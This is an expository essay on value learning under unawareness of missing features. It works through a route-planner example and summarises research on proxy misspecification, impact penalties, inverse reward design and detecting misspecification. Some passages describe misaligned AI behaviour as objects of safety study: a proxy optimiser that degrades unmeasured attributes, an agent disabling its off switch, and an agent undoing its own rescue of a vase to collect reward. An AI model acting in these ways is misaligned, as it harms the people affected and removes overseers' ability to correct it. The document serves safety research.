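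Grant and Quiggin accept that this reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme. They propose that a player treat herself as aware of everything relevant when the rest of the game is simple enough. For example, if new possibilities have always occurred to her at least five moves before they arose, she can rely on her model when five moves are left. Similarly, a planner could rely on its model for the last two streets of a familiar trip. But the rule depends on how complex the game seems to the player, and they require this perceived complexity to rise with awareness. A planner with only two features therefore perceives every trip as simple, and concludes that nothing is missing more readily than a planner that can represent more.

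### A utility for what nobody can describe

Neither counting nor induction shows whether a discovery would be welcome. In a theory published in 2017, Karni and Vierø assign a utility to undiscovered consequences, a number for how good or bad they are. In their example, a patient chooses between two medications. Each may succeed or fail, and each might have an unforeseen side effect. They write *x* for any consequence that isn't on the current list. A state specifies what each medication would do, so there are nine states, four with only success and failure and five that include *x*. With *n* known consequences and *m* actions, this augmented state space has (*n* + 1)^*m* states.

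Karni and Vierø infer beliefs and utilities from choices, so every option has to be something that somebody could deliver. Somebody could promise the patient whatever new consequence turns up, if any does, but not an unforeseen consequence in a state where both medications do only familiar things. An option may therefore give *x* only in the five states that contain it. For the same reason, they don't just add *x* to a standard model, where the options would include receiving *x* for certain.

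Seven axioms govern her preferences among lotteries over these options:

- Her ranking is consistent, with no cycles.
- No option is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be offset.
- Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.
- She is indifferent between lotteries that give the same chances of the same consequences in every state.
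- Making an option pay something better in one state that she thinks possible makes the option better.
- She isn't indifferent between all options.
- Her ranking of payoffs in the states containing *x* doesn't depend on what she would get in the other states.

Her preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when she acts as if she were maximizing expected utility, with a probability for every state, a utility for each known consequence and a number, *u*\*, for *x*. *u*\* is high if she is excited about the unknown and low if she fears it. An observer could in principle infer both *u*\* and the probability of *x* from her choices.

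Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medication succeeds 60 per cent of the time and, after years of use, the patient expects no surprises from it. The new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time and does something unforeseen in the remaining 10 per cent. Its expected value is therefore 0.7 + 0.1*u*\*, compared with 0.6 for the old one. She should stay with the old one only if *u*\* is below −1, meaning that she expects an unforeseen effect to be worse than failure by more than success is better than failure.

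The theory doesn't specify what *u*\* or the probability of *x* should be, and its axioms allow a discovery to either lower or raise that probability. Karni and Vierø observe that each newly mapped region of the Earth left fewer to find, while the discovery of DNA's structure suggested that biologists were more ignorant than they had thought.

Noise fits this framework badly because a loud trip on route A matches an entry already on the planner's list, so the planner would value it at −26. To count a loud trip as *x*, the designer has to read the entry as "20 minutes, 3 units of fuel and nothing else that matters". Any trip on route A might then turn out to be *x*, including trips the planner had already matched to the entry.

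### Discoveries over many periods

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions made over time. Discoveries make the tree of possible futures grow faster than an ordinary tree, because each one adds to the consequences that later actions might have. With two actions and one known consequence, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary tree that also starts with 4 branches has 16 after two periods and 64 after three.

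Nobody can plan in detail for consequences they can't describe, so Vierø adds two axioms that simplify the problem. According to the one she calls "Unknowns are Unknowns", the decision maker gives all undiscovered consequences the same value today, however far off their discovery may be. The other keeps her attitude to the unknown constant whatever she discovers. The value of a plan is then a sum over periods

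value today = E[ utility next period + β · (estimated value from then on) ]

where β discounts the future, and the estimate gives every consequence that she can't yet describe the same utility *u*\*. When she does discover something, she may change her plan, but she still regards the old one as right given what she was aware of at the time.

Vierø illustrates the theory with an investor who owns a factory that makes plastic for water bottles. A new kind of 3D printer could give the plastic another use, or somebody could find that it is toxic. In her model, asset prices and expectations of future prices fluctuate more than they would without such discoveries.

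She calls the constant attitude perhaps the most controversial of her axioms. It rules out treating a bad surprise as a sign that further surprises will be bad. She defends it by arguing that the decision maker knows nothing about how good undiscovered consequences tend to be. But a value learner with a record of corrections does know something about this. If the last three features that users raised were all drawbacks of fast roads, the designer has reason to expect that the fourth will be one too.

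### What asking is worth

In the last part of their paper, Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that decides whether to look for something it can't describe. It has probabilities over a set of causal models, and suspects that the true model isn't among them. Let ξ be the chance that an action leads to an observation that none of its models can explain, and let *v*\* be its best guess at how well things will go from then on. It values the action at

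ξ · *v*\* + (1 − ξ) · (value of the action under its current models)

The chance ξ can differ between actions, and the agent revises it as it observes more. But *v*\* is the same for every action, because the agent has no idea what it would find.

A higher chance of surprise raises an action's expected value only if *v*\* is above the action's value under the current models. Halpern and colleagues point out that novelty is attractive only when the familiar options look poor. In the tribe's model, a morning with the ritual is worth 9 and a morning without it is worth 0. If the tribe counts only one morning and assumes that skipping the ritual has a 30 per cent chance of an inexplicable result, it would skip the ritual only if *v*\* were above 30.

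Halpern and colleagues don't give a numerical example with ξ and *v*\*, but the route planner provides one for a single trip. Suppose it can ask residents about the roads before choosing, which costs the user 2 points, and that ξ is 0.3 for asking and zero for simply taking route A. If the residents tell it nothing new, it takes A, for a total of −28. With a guess of −20 for *v*\*, asking is worth

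0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × (−28) = −25.6

which narrowly beats A at −26, so the planner asks.

A guess of −20 is far too optimistic, though. If the planner learned about noise, it would take route B, which is truly worth −37, and the 2 points for asking would bring that down to −39. With this accurate value of *v*\*, asking is worth

0.3 × (−39) + 0.7 × (−28) = −31.3

so the planner takes A without asking. Yet learning about noise would have raised the true value of the trip from −42 to −39. The planner asks when its guess is wrong and stops asking when its guess is right.

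Different numbers would not fix this. Asking beats A only if *v*\* is above about −21.3, so the planner must expect a discovery to leave the user better off than it thinks she already is. Noise can only lower a route's value, and no route scores above −26 even before the planner accounts for noise, so the best possible outcome of asking and learning about noise is −28, including the penalty for asking. A planner with an accurate *v*\* therefore never asks when the missing feature can only lower a route's value.

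The planner wrongly compares −39, which includes noise, with −26, which doesn't. It has never discounted the known action for its hidden cost. Halpern and colleagues' agents are less prone to this error because they can normally observe their own utility. In another of their examples, a colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, unaware that people might breed them. He expects a utility of −1 and gets −5, so he learns that his model was wrong. A route planner doesn't observe what a trip was worth to the user. It calculates −26 from the minutes and fuel, so the result matches its prediction every time.

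### What a value learner must add

The planner therefore has to apply its doubt to route A as well. Suppose the 30 per cent is its probability that there is a drawback like noise, which asking would be certain to reveal. Then A is worth 0.3 × (−42) + 0.7 × (−26) = −30.8. Karni and Vierø's theory would give A the same value if a loud trip counted as *x* and *u*\* were −42. Asking is still worth −31.3, so it is worse than A by 0.5 instead of 5.3. On a single trip, asking loses 2 points for a 30 per cent chance of gaining 5, which is an average gain of 1.5.

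The comparison between the two methods changes if the planner can reuse the answer. The table shows both methods for one trip and for ten, with the planner asking only once.

| Choice | A not discounted | A discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Take A, one trip | −26 | −30.8 |
| Ask first, one trip | −31.3 | −31.3 |
| Take A, ten trips | −260 | −308 |
| Ask first, ten trips | −295 | −295 |

Over ten trips, asking comes out 13 points better than not asking with the discount and 35 points worse without it. Without the discount, each further trip makes asking look worse, although the answer would become more useful.

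This calculation uses −42 and −37, which a planner unaware of noise can't know. But the designer doesn't need the level of either. What matters is the difference a discovery makes, and past corrections provide some evidence about that. Each time somebody added a feature, the designer could have used the new formula to score both the old recommendation and the new one. Suppose four of the last ten additions changed the recommended route, each for a gain of 5 points, and the other six changed nothing. The average gain is then 2 points per trip. If an open question has a 15 per cent chance of revealing a new feature, then over *n* trips asking is worth

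0.15 × 2 × *n* − 2

which is positive from the seventh trip on. This average also replaces *u*\*, which in Karni and Vierø's theory expresses the decision maker's own fear or excitement. A planner acting for somebody else should use an estimate of what discoveries are worth to her.

The 15 per cent should come from answers to open questions rather than from complaints, because people complain about what went wrong on a trip and may never mention what they would have preferred. When different questions tend to uncover different things, a learner choosing between them needs a separate estimate of the gain from each, not a single average. For example, residents are more likely to mention noise, and a mechanic is more likely to mention potholes.

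The designer also has to decide what counts as a discovery. Halpern and colleagues' ξ is the chance of an observation that is impossible under every current model. The planner's model of how people choose gives every choice a nonzero probability, so ξ is zero for a planner that only watches the driver.

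## Choosing actions while features are missing

The planner has to recommend a route every morning, whatever its beliefs about missing features. If it maximises −minutes − 2 · fuel, it sends the user down route A and she loses 5 points a trip. The loss is that small only because the planner is choosing between two existing roads. A planner that could also retime traffic lights and redirect lorries would keep finding new ways to save minutes, many of which would make more noise.

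### How an incomplete goal can drive value down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of optimisation does more harm than good. In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with each of them. An undesirable attribute such as noise would be replaced by its opposite, quiet. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is feasible only if C(*s*) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The robot receives a proxy, a utility function that depends on fewer than *L* attributes, and keeps changing the world to raise it.

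Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The result below uses illustrative starting values and assumes the robot moves resources evenly.

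| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first, but the harm it does later outweighs that help. The damage stops at 14.1 because this formula squares the attributes, so a negative value uses resources just as a positive one does. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees resources for the proxy, however low the attribute already is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state.

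Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy leads to disaster. Suppose that, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* to the person is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some *u*, at least one incomplete proxy allows the robot to avoid this outcome.

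Roughly, compactness means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce it, because each further gain in revenue is worth less to the person or takes more resources. If the rate of exchange is constant, the outcome depends on that rate. Suppose each minute the planner saves adds *k* units of noise. The user then gains 1 − 4*k* points per minute saved, so if *k* is below a quarter, the planner keeps helping her as long as there are minutes to save. The theorem describes a limit and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. A planner that only picks among existing roads can never lose more than the difference between the best road and the worst.

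A proxy can also fail badly without leaving anything out. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching a goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means to the goal. If the proxy gives that state a twentieth of the goal's reward and is right about everything else, the agent maximizes its average proxy reward by staying there forever. Similarly, a car might never leave the petrol station if its designer added "full tank" to the planner's formula as a goal in itself.

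### Correcting the proxy or holding everything else still

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot might wreck an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from missing attributes only when it uses them to increase the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as how much the person's utility rises when a small amount of resources is added to that attribute. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the proxy also increase the person's utility.

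In the recommender example, an attribute at level *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right two attributes. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designers have to stop the robot, which happens to be the point of highest possible utility. To do this, they must know about all four attributes and keep watching them. The remedy would help a designer who is aware of noise but has no sensor for it, but not one who has never thought of noise.

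The other remedy is to forbid any change to unmentioned attributes, so that any gain on the proxy is also a gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone. A cruder version penalises every departure from the status quo. Suppose route B is the status quo for the user and the residents along both roads, and the planner must subtract 8 points for any switch. A's lead of 7 points is smaller than the penalty, so the planner stays with B and the user keeps the 5 points she would have lost by switching.

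Then a new road opens, adding route C, which takes 22 minutes, uses 3 units of fuel and has a noise level of 1. Route C is 5 points better than B, both by the planner's formula and in reality, but the penalty blocks it, along with every other improvement worth less than 8 points.

If the user already drives A, the penalty has no effect at first, because the planner prefers A anyway. But once the designer adds road noise to the formula, the penalty keeps the planner from switching to B, because B leads by only 5 points, less than the penalty. A designer who uses such a penalty should suspend it after each discovery. Penalizing change is based on the assumption that unnamed features are in good shape now and that change is more likely to damage them than to improve them. That is reasonable for a kitchen that somebody has arranged to suit herself, but much less so for a road that nobody chose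 for its quiet.

### Keeping options open

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what the agent is able to achieve. They call their method attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies extra reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, which need not resemble what people want. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most that the agent could still collect on Rᵢ after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

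reward(*s*, *a*) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where λ sets how cautious it is.

The tests used small grid worlds, with random numbers as the extra rewards. In one, the direct route to the agent's goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. An ordinary learner takes that route, but the cautious agent goes round the crate, although its reward doesn't mention crates. As few as five random rewards were enough to produce this behaviour. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to reach, including goals that nobody has listed. The method relies on the assumption that damage to an unnamed feature will usually make other goals harder to reach.

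The agent's behaviour depends on what it compares the world with. When it compared the world with its starting state, it interfered with a moving pallet that it should have left alone. When it compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it rescued a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also penalise gains in ability, since an agent that disables its off switch becomes able to achieve more. A version that planned several steps ahead passed all five of their tests, but one that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test because the effect of disabling the switch came too late to count towards the penalty.

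*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original method has no principled way to choose λ and gives no guarantee about how often things go wrong. Its own method adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This requires a way to tell which outcomes were undesirable, and a measure that covers only minutes and fuel would never count a trip as undesirable for being noisy.

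Attainable utility preservation would do little about noise. The car reaches the same destination on A as on B and can do the same things next. The user has an unpleasant drive and the residents sleep badly, but the planner loses no options. Random rewards therefore give it no reason to treat a loud street differently from a quiet one.

### Planning for the worst case

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. The designer wrote the function with certain situations in mind, so it is informative only about those. If *w* is the vector of true weights, the robot assumes that

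P(written reward | *w*) ∝ exp( β · E[ *w* · features of the behaviour it produces in training ] )

where β measures how good designers are at writing rewards. Two sets of true weights that call for the same behaviour in training therefore get about the same support from the written reward, however much they differ elsewhere.

In the experiments, a designer prepares a robot for grass, dirt and a target, but forgets that lava might exist. Lava then covers 5 per cent of the test maps. The written reward contains no information about lava, so the robot's posterior includes weights under which lava is terrible. The robot samples weights from this posterior and picks the path that does best under the least favourable of them. It mostly avoided lava, even when it had only 50 raw numbers for each square and no lava indicator. It did much worse when the designer wrote the reward for the labels from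 a classifier that marks each square as grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to infer weights on the raw numbers from behaviour planned on the labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers.

None of this works unless the unnamed feature affects the robot's input in some way. Suppose the route planner has a noise meter, but all the roads in its training data were equally loud, so the weight on noise could be 0 or 4. On average, A beats B by 1 point. In the worst case, A is worth −42 and B −37, so the cautious planner picks B. Without the meter, A ranks first under every pair of weights, so the cautious planner picks A.

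Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, a trip whose value is zero under all the weights. The choice of reference doesn't affect averages, but it can reverse a worst-case ranking:

| Trip that counts as zero | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minutes, fuel or noise | −42 | −37 | B |
| Route A | 0 | −7 | A |
| Route B | −5 | 0 | B |

If the current route is the reference, the planner keeps to it, much as it would under a status-quo penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points and got the best results from the average features of the training behaviour, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. Their robot in effect assumes that unfamiliar things are bad. The researchers admit that it would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava, since it has seen neither before.

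Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that learns from rewards and has a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined posterior probability reaches a threshold β, say 95 per cent, and follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor might do much better or when every policy has a worst case of zero. They prove that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

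Now take any event that has never happened. The chance that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / *p*

where *p* is the prior of one particular model. This model makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can tell the two apart, so the gloomy copy keeps pace with the truth. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models that the agent considers, and causing the event always looks like the worst thing it could do. If *p* is one in a thousand, keeping the chance below 1 per cent takes a β of at least 0.99999. Nobody has to describe the event or even think of it.

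The method requires that the true world be among the agent's models and that the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards can reveal the event. Taking route A could be such an event for the planner. If the user has always driven B herself, a pessimistic enough planner will probably not be the first to take A. The method is also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

That protection ends when she takes A because of roadworks. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the action with the higher reward more than half the time. They see this as potentially welcome, and it is when the reward is correct. But if the reward counts only minutes and fuel, A has the higher reward, and the planner could come to choose it far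 more often than she ever did. A mentor who has never noticed the noise would give no protection.

### Whether any option can be better than another

All these policies assume that some options are better than others, even if the planner can't tell which. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that for some goals no such comparison is justified. The essay, part of the series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, counting all consequences, however distant.

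He replaces expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value, which takes four steps to calculate:

1. List the hypotheses one is aware of and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Split each of them into finer scenarios, as rough stand-ins for possible worlds that nobody can fully describe.
3. Give each scenario a value, and use a whole set of probability distributions over the scenarios, because the evidence doesn't single one out.
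4. Calculate the strategy's expected value under every distribution in the set.

One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution. If each has the higher expected value under some of them, the two are incomparable.

Suppose hidden features could favour either of the planner's routes by up to *h* points. A's lead over B then lies between 7 − *h* and 7 + *h*. If *h* is 5, A is better. If *h* is 10, the lead lies between −3 and 17, so the routes are incomparable. Making A a minute faster certainly improves it, but its lead over B then lies between −2 and 18, so the routes are still incomparable.

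DiGiovanni argues that the range is nearly always this wide for impartial altruists. The possibilities people think of depend on their interests, their reading and whom they talk to, so nobody can treat them as a fair sample of those still missing. The hypotheses people do have are also very coarse. His example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Suppose such work makes a future run by rogue AIs 2 percentage points less likely and one run by benevolent humans 1 point more likely, with the remaining probability going to other outcomes. On one set of values, in which the benevolent future is worth 2, the work gains 0.0058 units of value. If that future is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the work loses 0.0122. DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up, because he thinks nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. He concludes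 that impartial altruists should suspend judgement about which strategy is better, and that any reason to choose must come from somewhere other than the impartial good.

Some philosophers think the ranges are much narrower. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per 100 dollars. DiGiovanni replies that this underestimates how easily such work could backfire. Another common response is that unknown effects cancel out, since nobody has reason to expect them to favour one side. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of a bias is different from knowing that it averages zero. Someone who discovers an unexpected drawback of a plan has some reason to expect more, but no clear way to tell how many.

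*The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story from a 2026 essay competition, replies mainly to the empirical part of the argument. In the story, each station on a train line is a choice. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and the second is whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to do so. Later choices are steadily less clear, and the train eventually reaches realistic ones, such as whether to try to convince the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. If someone who thinks extinction is bad is justified in refusing to press the button, then distant consequences don't rule out every comparison. DiGiovanni would need to show that comparisons stop being justified before the first realistic choice.

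A reader objected that the button proves little because its description already includes its long-term consequences. The second station is harder to dismiss because the AI might fail. In the story, though, a humanity that survived the attempt might be better prepared for the next one, and this worry grows at each stop. The story's guide gets off well before the realistic choices and admits that she can't say where the border is. DiGiovanni has conceded that some comparisons would plausibly be possible with far more evidence and better models of the cosmos, so his conclusion depends on how little people know now. The story shows that he hasn't located the border, but it contains no real choice on the safe side of it.

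One can also question whether impartiality requires weighing every possible consequence. A judge counts as impartial if she is competent and unbiased, and economists sometimes require only that a ranking stay the same when people swap places. A planner could meet either standard while considering a handful of effects. This is a fair point about the word, but it doesn't help somebody who cares about all the consequences. A related proposal, bracketing, is to decide by the effects one can weigh and set the others aside, but effects can be grouped in many ways, and different groupings can favour different options.

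### What a narrower task changes

DiGiovanni accepts that people can often make precise enough estimates when their goals are local. His conclusion also doesn't apply to a learner with a narrower task if several premises hold. One is that the learner's goal covers only a limited set of consequences, such as how one user's trips go for her. This makes options easier to compare, but the other consequences still occur. A planner that serves only the user can rank the routes while the residents lose sleep.

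The designer also needs a reason to put a limit on what the missing features are worth. Suppose the designer checks how far each of the last ten additions to the formula shifted the gap between two routes, and the largest shift was 6 points. If the next discovery is like the earlier ones, the chance that it will shift the gap more than any of them did is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. There is then at least a 91 per cent chance that A, which leads by 7 points, will still be ahead after the next discovery. Noise would be one of the exceptions, because it shifts the gap by 12 points.

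This calculation covers a single discovery, and several small ones could add up to more than 7. It also assumes that undiscovered features resemble the discovered ones, an assumption DiGiovanni attacks. His worry applies on a small scale too, because designers tend to start with the features that are easy to measure. In a narrow task, though, the designer can check the assumption against later discoveries, as long as mistakes come to light and the planner can undo them. When the lead is smaller than the limit, the planner cannot justify ranking one route above the other, but it can still show the user both and let her choose.

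## Detecting that a feature is missing

When the planner shows the user both routes and lets her choose, her choice is also evidence about its formula. If she keeps taking a route that scores badly on minutes and fuel, the formula may be missing a feature. But people also make mistakes, so the planner needs a way to distinguish a careless choice from a sensible one made for a reason it can't represent.

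### How random the person looks

The choice model in the earlier examples left out a number, usually written β, which measures how reliably people pick what suits them. With it, the noisy-choice model is

P(option) = *e*^(β · value of the option) / Σ *e*^(β · value of each available option)

At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one. If A scores *d* points more than B, the chance that she picks B is 1/(1 + *e*^(β*d*)). Designers usually fix β in advance, and the earlier examples use β = 1.

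In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot estimate β from the person's behaviour. If the robot's hypotheses include what she wants, some set of weights makes her behaviour look nearly optimal, and the estimate of β is high under those weights. If no weights do, her behaviour looks nearly random and β is low under all of them. Bobu and colleagues treat a low β under every hypothesis as a sign that the hypothesis space can't explain her behaviour. They extended the method in 2020.

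Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an estimate of β can't be interpreted until the weights have a fixed scale. Bobu and colleagues fix the scale by giving every weight vector a length of one. In the route example, requiring the weights on minutes and fuel to add up to one also fixes the scale.

Estimating β corrects one of the planner's earlier mistakes. When the user took B every morning, the planner became almost certain that she cared only about fuel. If it can also consider β = 0, it settles on that value after a year of trips on B. At β = 0, each of its three hypotheses gives every trip a probability of one half, so the trips no longer favour any hypothesis, and each returns to a probability of one third. The planner still ranks A first, but the estimate of zero is a sign that its formula doesn't explain her choices.

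The right response to that sign depends on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working together with a person could stop and ask once β is below some threshold under every hypothesis. A robot doing a job near somebody could dismiss a push it can't explain and carry on. Dismissing such pushes is a poor default for a value learner, because they are the ones most likely to be about a missing feature.

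### Demonstrations and pushes

For the 2020 paper, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had variables for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Nobody can list every path a person might have shown, so the researchers used 1,500 sampled paths as the alternatives.

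| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear favourite, and low β |
| Keep the cup away from their body, with a different starting position | No | In some cases, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
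| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

When the starting position changed, the robot went wrong because some people who kept the cup away from themselves incidentally kept it away from the laptop too. For those who passed close to the laptop, β was low. With the table, the robot had the right feature, but most people still looked unreliable because they lowered the cup gradually. By the robot's formula, the best path lowers the cup to the table at once and then slides it along.

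Physical corrections need a faster method, since the robot has to respond while somebody is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. In the 2020 version, the estimate is

β = *k* / ( 2λ · ( ‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖² ) )

where *k* is the number of dimensions a push has and λ is the cost of effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which is close to the smallest push that would lower it, so β is high. Someone who wants the cup further from her body pushes mostly sideways. If the cup also drops a little, a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so β is low and the robot has reason to doubt that she was correcting the height.

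The researchers told another 12 people which feature to correct and collected single pushes from them. They then calculated β as if the robot did or didn't have that feature, and β was significantly higher when the robot had it (*p* = 0.0017). These labelled pushes also gave the robot its reference values for the next study.

In that study, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. One version of the robot learned fully from every push. A more cautious version learned less from pushes that its features were less likely to explain. When the feature was missing, the cautious version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (*p* = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, both versions did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning in the cautious version,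 but they didn't rate it as better at the task or at understanding them. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle can avoid drawing a false conclusion about height, but it still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

### Eight residents out of ten

The following calculation is an illustration and not one of Bobu and colleagues' experiments. Ten residents each choose between A and B, and eight of them take B. If minutes and fuel are both costs, A's lead is never negative, so the planner can't give B a probability above one half. The probability of these ten choices is *p*⁸(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the chance that a resident takes B. It rises until *p* reaches 0.8, so the planner does best at its limit of one half:

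0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098

That is the figure for coin-flipping, and no weighting of minutes and fuel as costs beats it. A model with the true weight on noise puts B ahead by 5 points. With β at 0.28 it gives B a probability of 0.8, and the choices a probability of

0.8⁸ · 0.2² = 0.0067

The planner's estimate of β is zero, its lowest possible value, but the evidence favors a missing feature over random choice by only about 7 to 1. Even that ratio overstates the evidence, because we picked β after seeing the choices. If every value of *p* between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the ratio is about 4 to 1. A model in which people like B for its scenery could fit the choices just as well, so the evidence isn't specific to noise.

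Bobu and colleagues admit that a robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise in what the person does, and call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. If only six residents had taken B instead of eight, their choices would be just 1.2 times as likely under the best model with a missing feature as under coin-flipping. The problem gets worse if the planner estimates a single β for all its data. Suppose it also has 90 choices between equally quiet roads, where the formula favors one road by about as much as it favors A over B, and residents took the favored road 81 times. Then 83 of the 100 choices agree with the formula. The residents seem to care about minutes and fuel but to be careless sometimes, so the planner treats the eight trips on B as mistakes. To notice the problem, it has to estimate β separately for the choice between A and B.

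More data can settle whether the choices are random. If 80 of 100 residents took B, the ratio would be more than 200 million to 1. But Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer hypothesis space also needs more varied data, because it is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits. A planner that allows weights of either sign can reach 0.0067 with no noise variable by assuming that residents enjoy driving. More trips on A and B would only support this assumption. To test it, the planner would have to see which road residents take when the quieter one is also shorter.

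### Other causes of the same signal

Suppose eight of the ten residents took route B because they had never heard of route A, and the two who knew both roads took A. Minutes and fuel then explain every choice, and the planner is wrong about which options people had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

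One experiment tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. Simulated people demonstrated paths through four small grid worlds containing lava. The mismatches fell into five classes, according to how the person's options overlapped with the ones the robot assumed and whether the best option was available to the person. Each class had 24 random cases. The median loss was zero in all five, so the mismatch often made no difference to how well the robot did. The average loss was at most 0.23 in four classes and 2.06 in the fifth.

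In that class, the person has options that the robot hasn't considered, and the robot assumes she has options that she lacks, including the best one. Her choice can then be the worst one on the robot's list, leading the robot to infer the opposite of what she wants. For example, if a driver takes a 40-minute detour because every faster road is flooded, a planner that doesn't have data on the floods and allows positive weights on driving time could infer that she loves long drives.

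Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a person has too many options may be safer than assuming too few. In their experiments, assuming too many helped slightly on average when the person did have the best option. It doesn't help with the eight residents, because assuming that they knew about A misled the planner. A mismatch between the assumed and actual options is easy to detect only when somebody picks an option outside the set the robot was assuming.

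A wrong assumption about how people choose can also look like a missing feature, and Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't tell the two apart. For example, the residents might take B out of habit, because A opened only last month. A wrong assumption can make even the correct formula fit the data badly. A planner that includes noise with the right weight, but fixes β at 1, predicts that 99.3 per cent of residents will take B. It gives eight out of ten a probability of about 0.00004, far below what coin-flipping would give, so a designer who trusted that figure would look for a missing feature when only β was wrong.

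The residents may also differ. Eight of them might always take B and two always take A, or all ten might take B on four days out of five. One trip each wouldn't distinguish these cases, but ten trips each would, because someone who takes B four days out of five has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of taking A ten times in a row. If the residents differ, the planner needs a noise variable and a separate weight for each person. Without separate weights, adding noise would fix the recommendation for eight people but make it worse for the other two.

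The designer can separate these causes by changing the situation, whereas watching more of the same trips won't separate them all. For example, the designer could tell all ten residents about both routes and see whether anyone switches. On a day when A is quiet, people who avoid noise have a reason to take it, while people who follow a habit will probably stay on B.

### Neglected features on a known list

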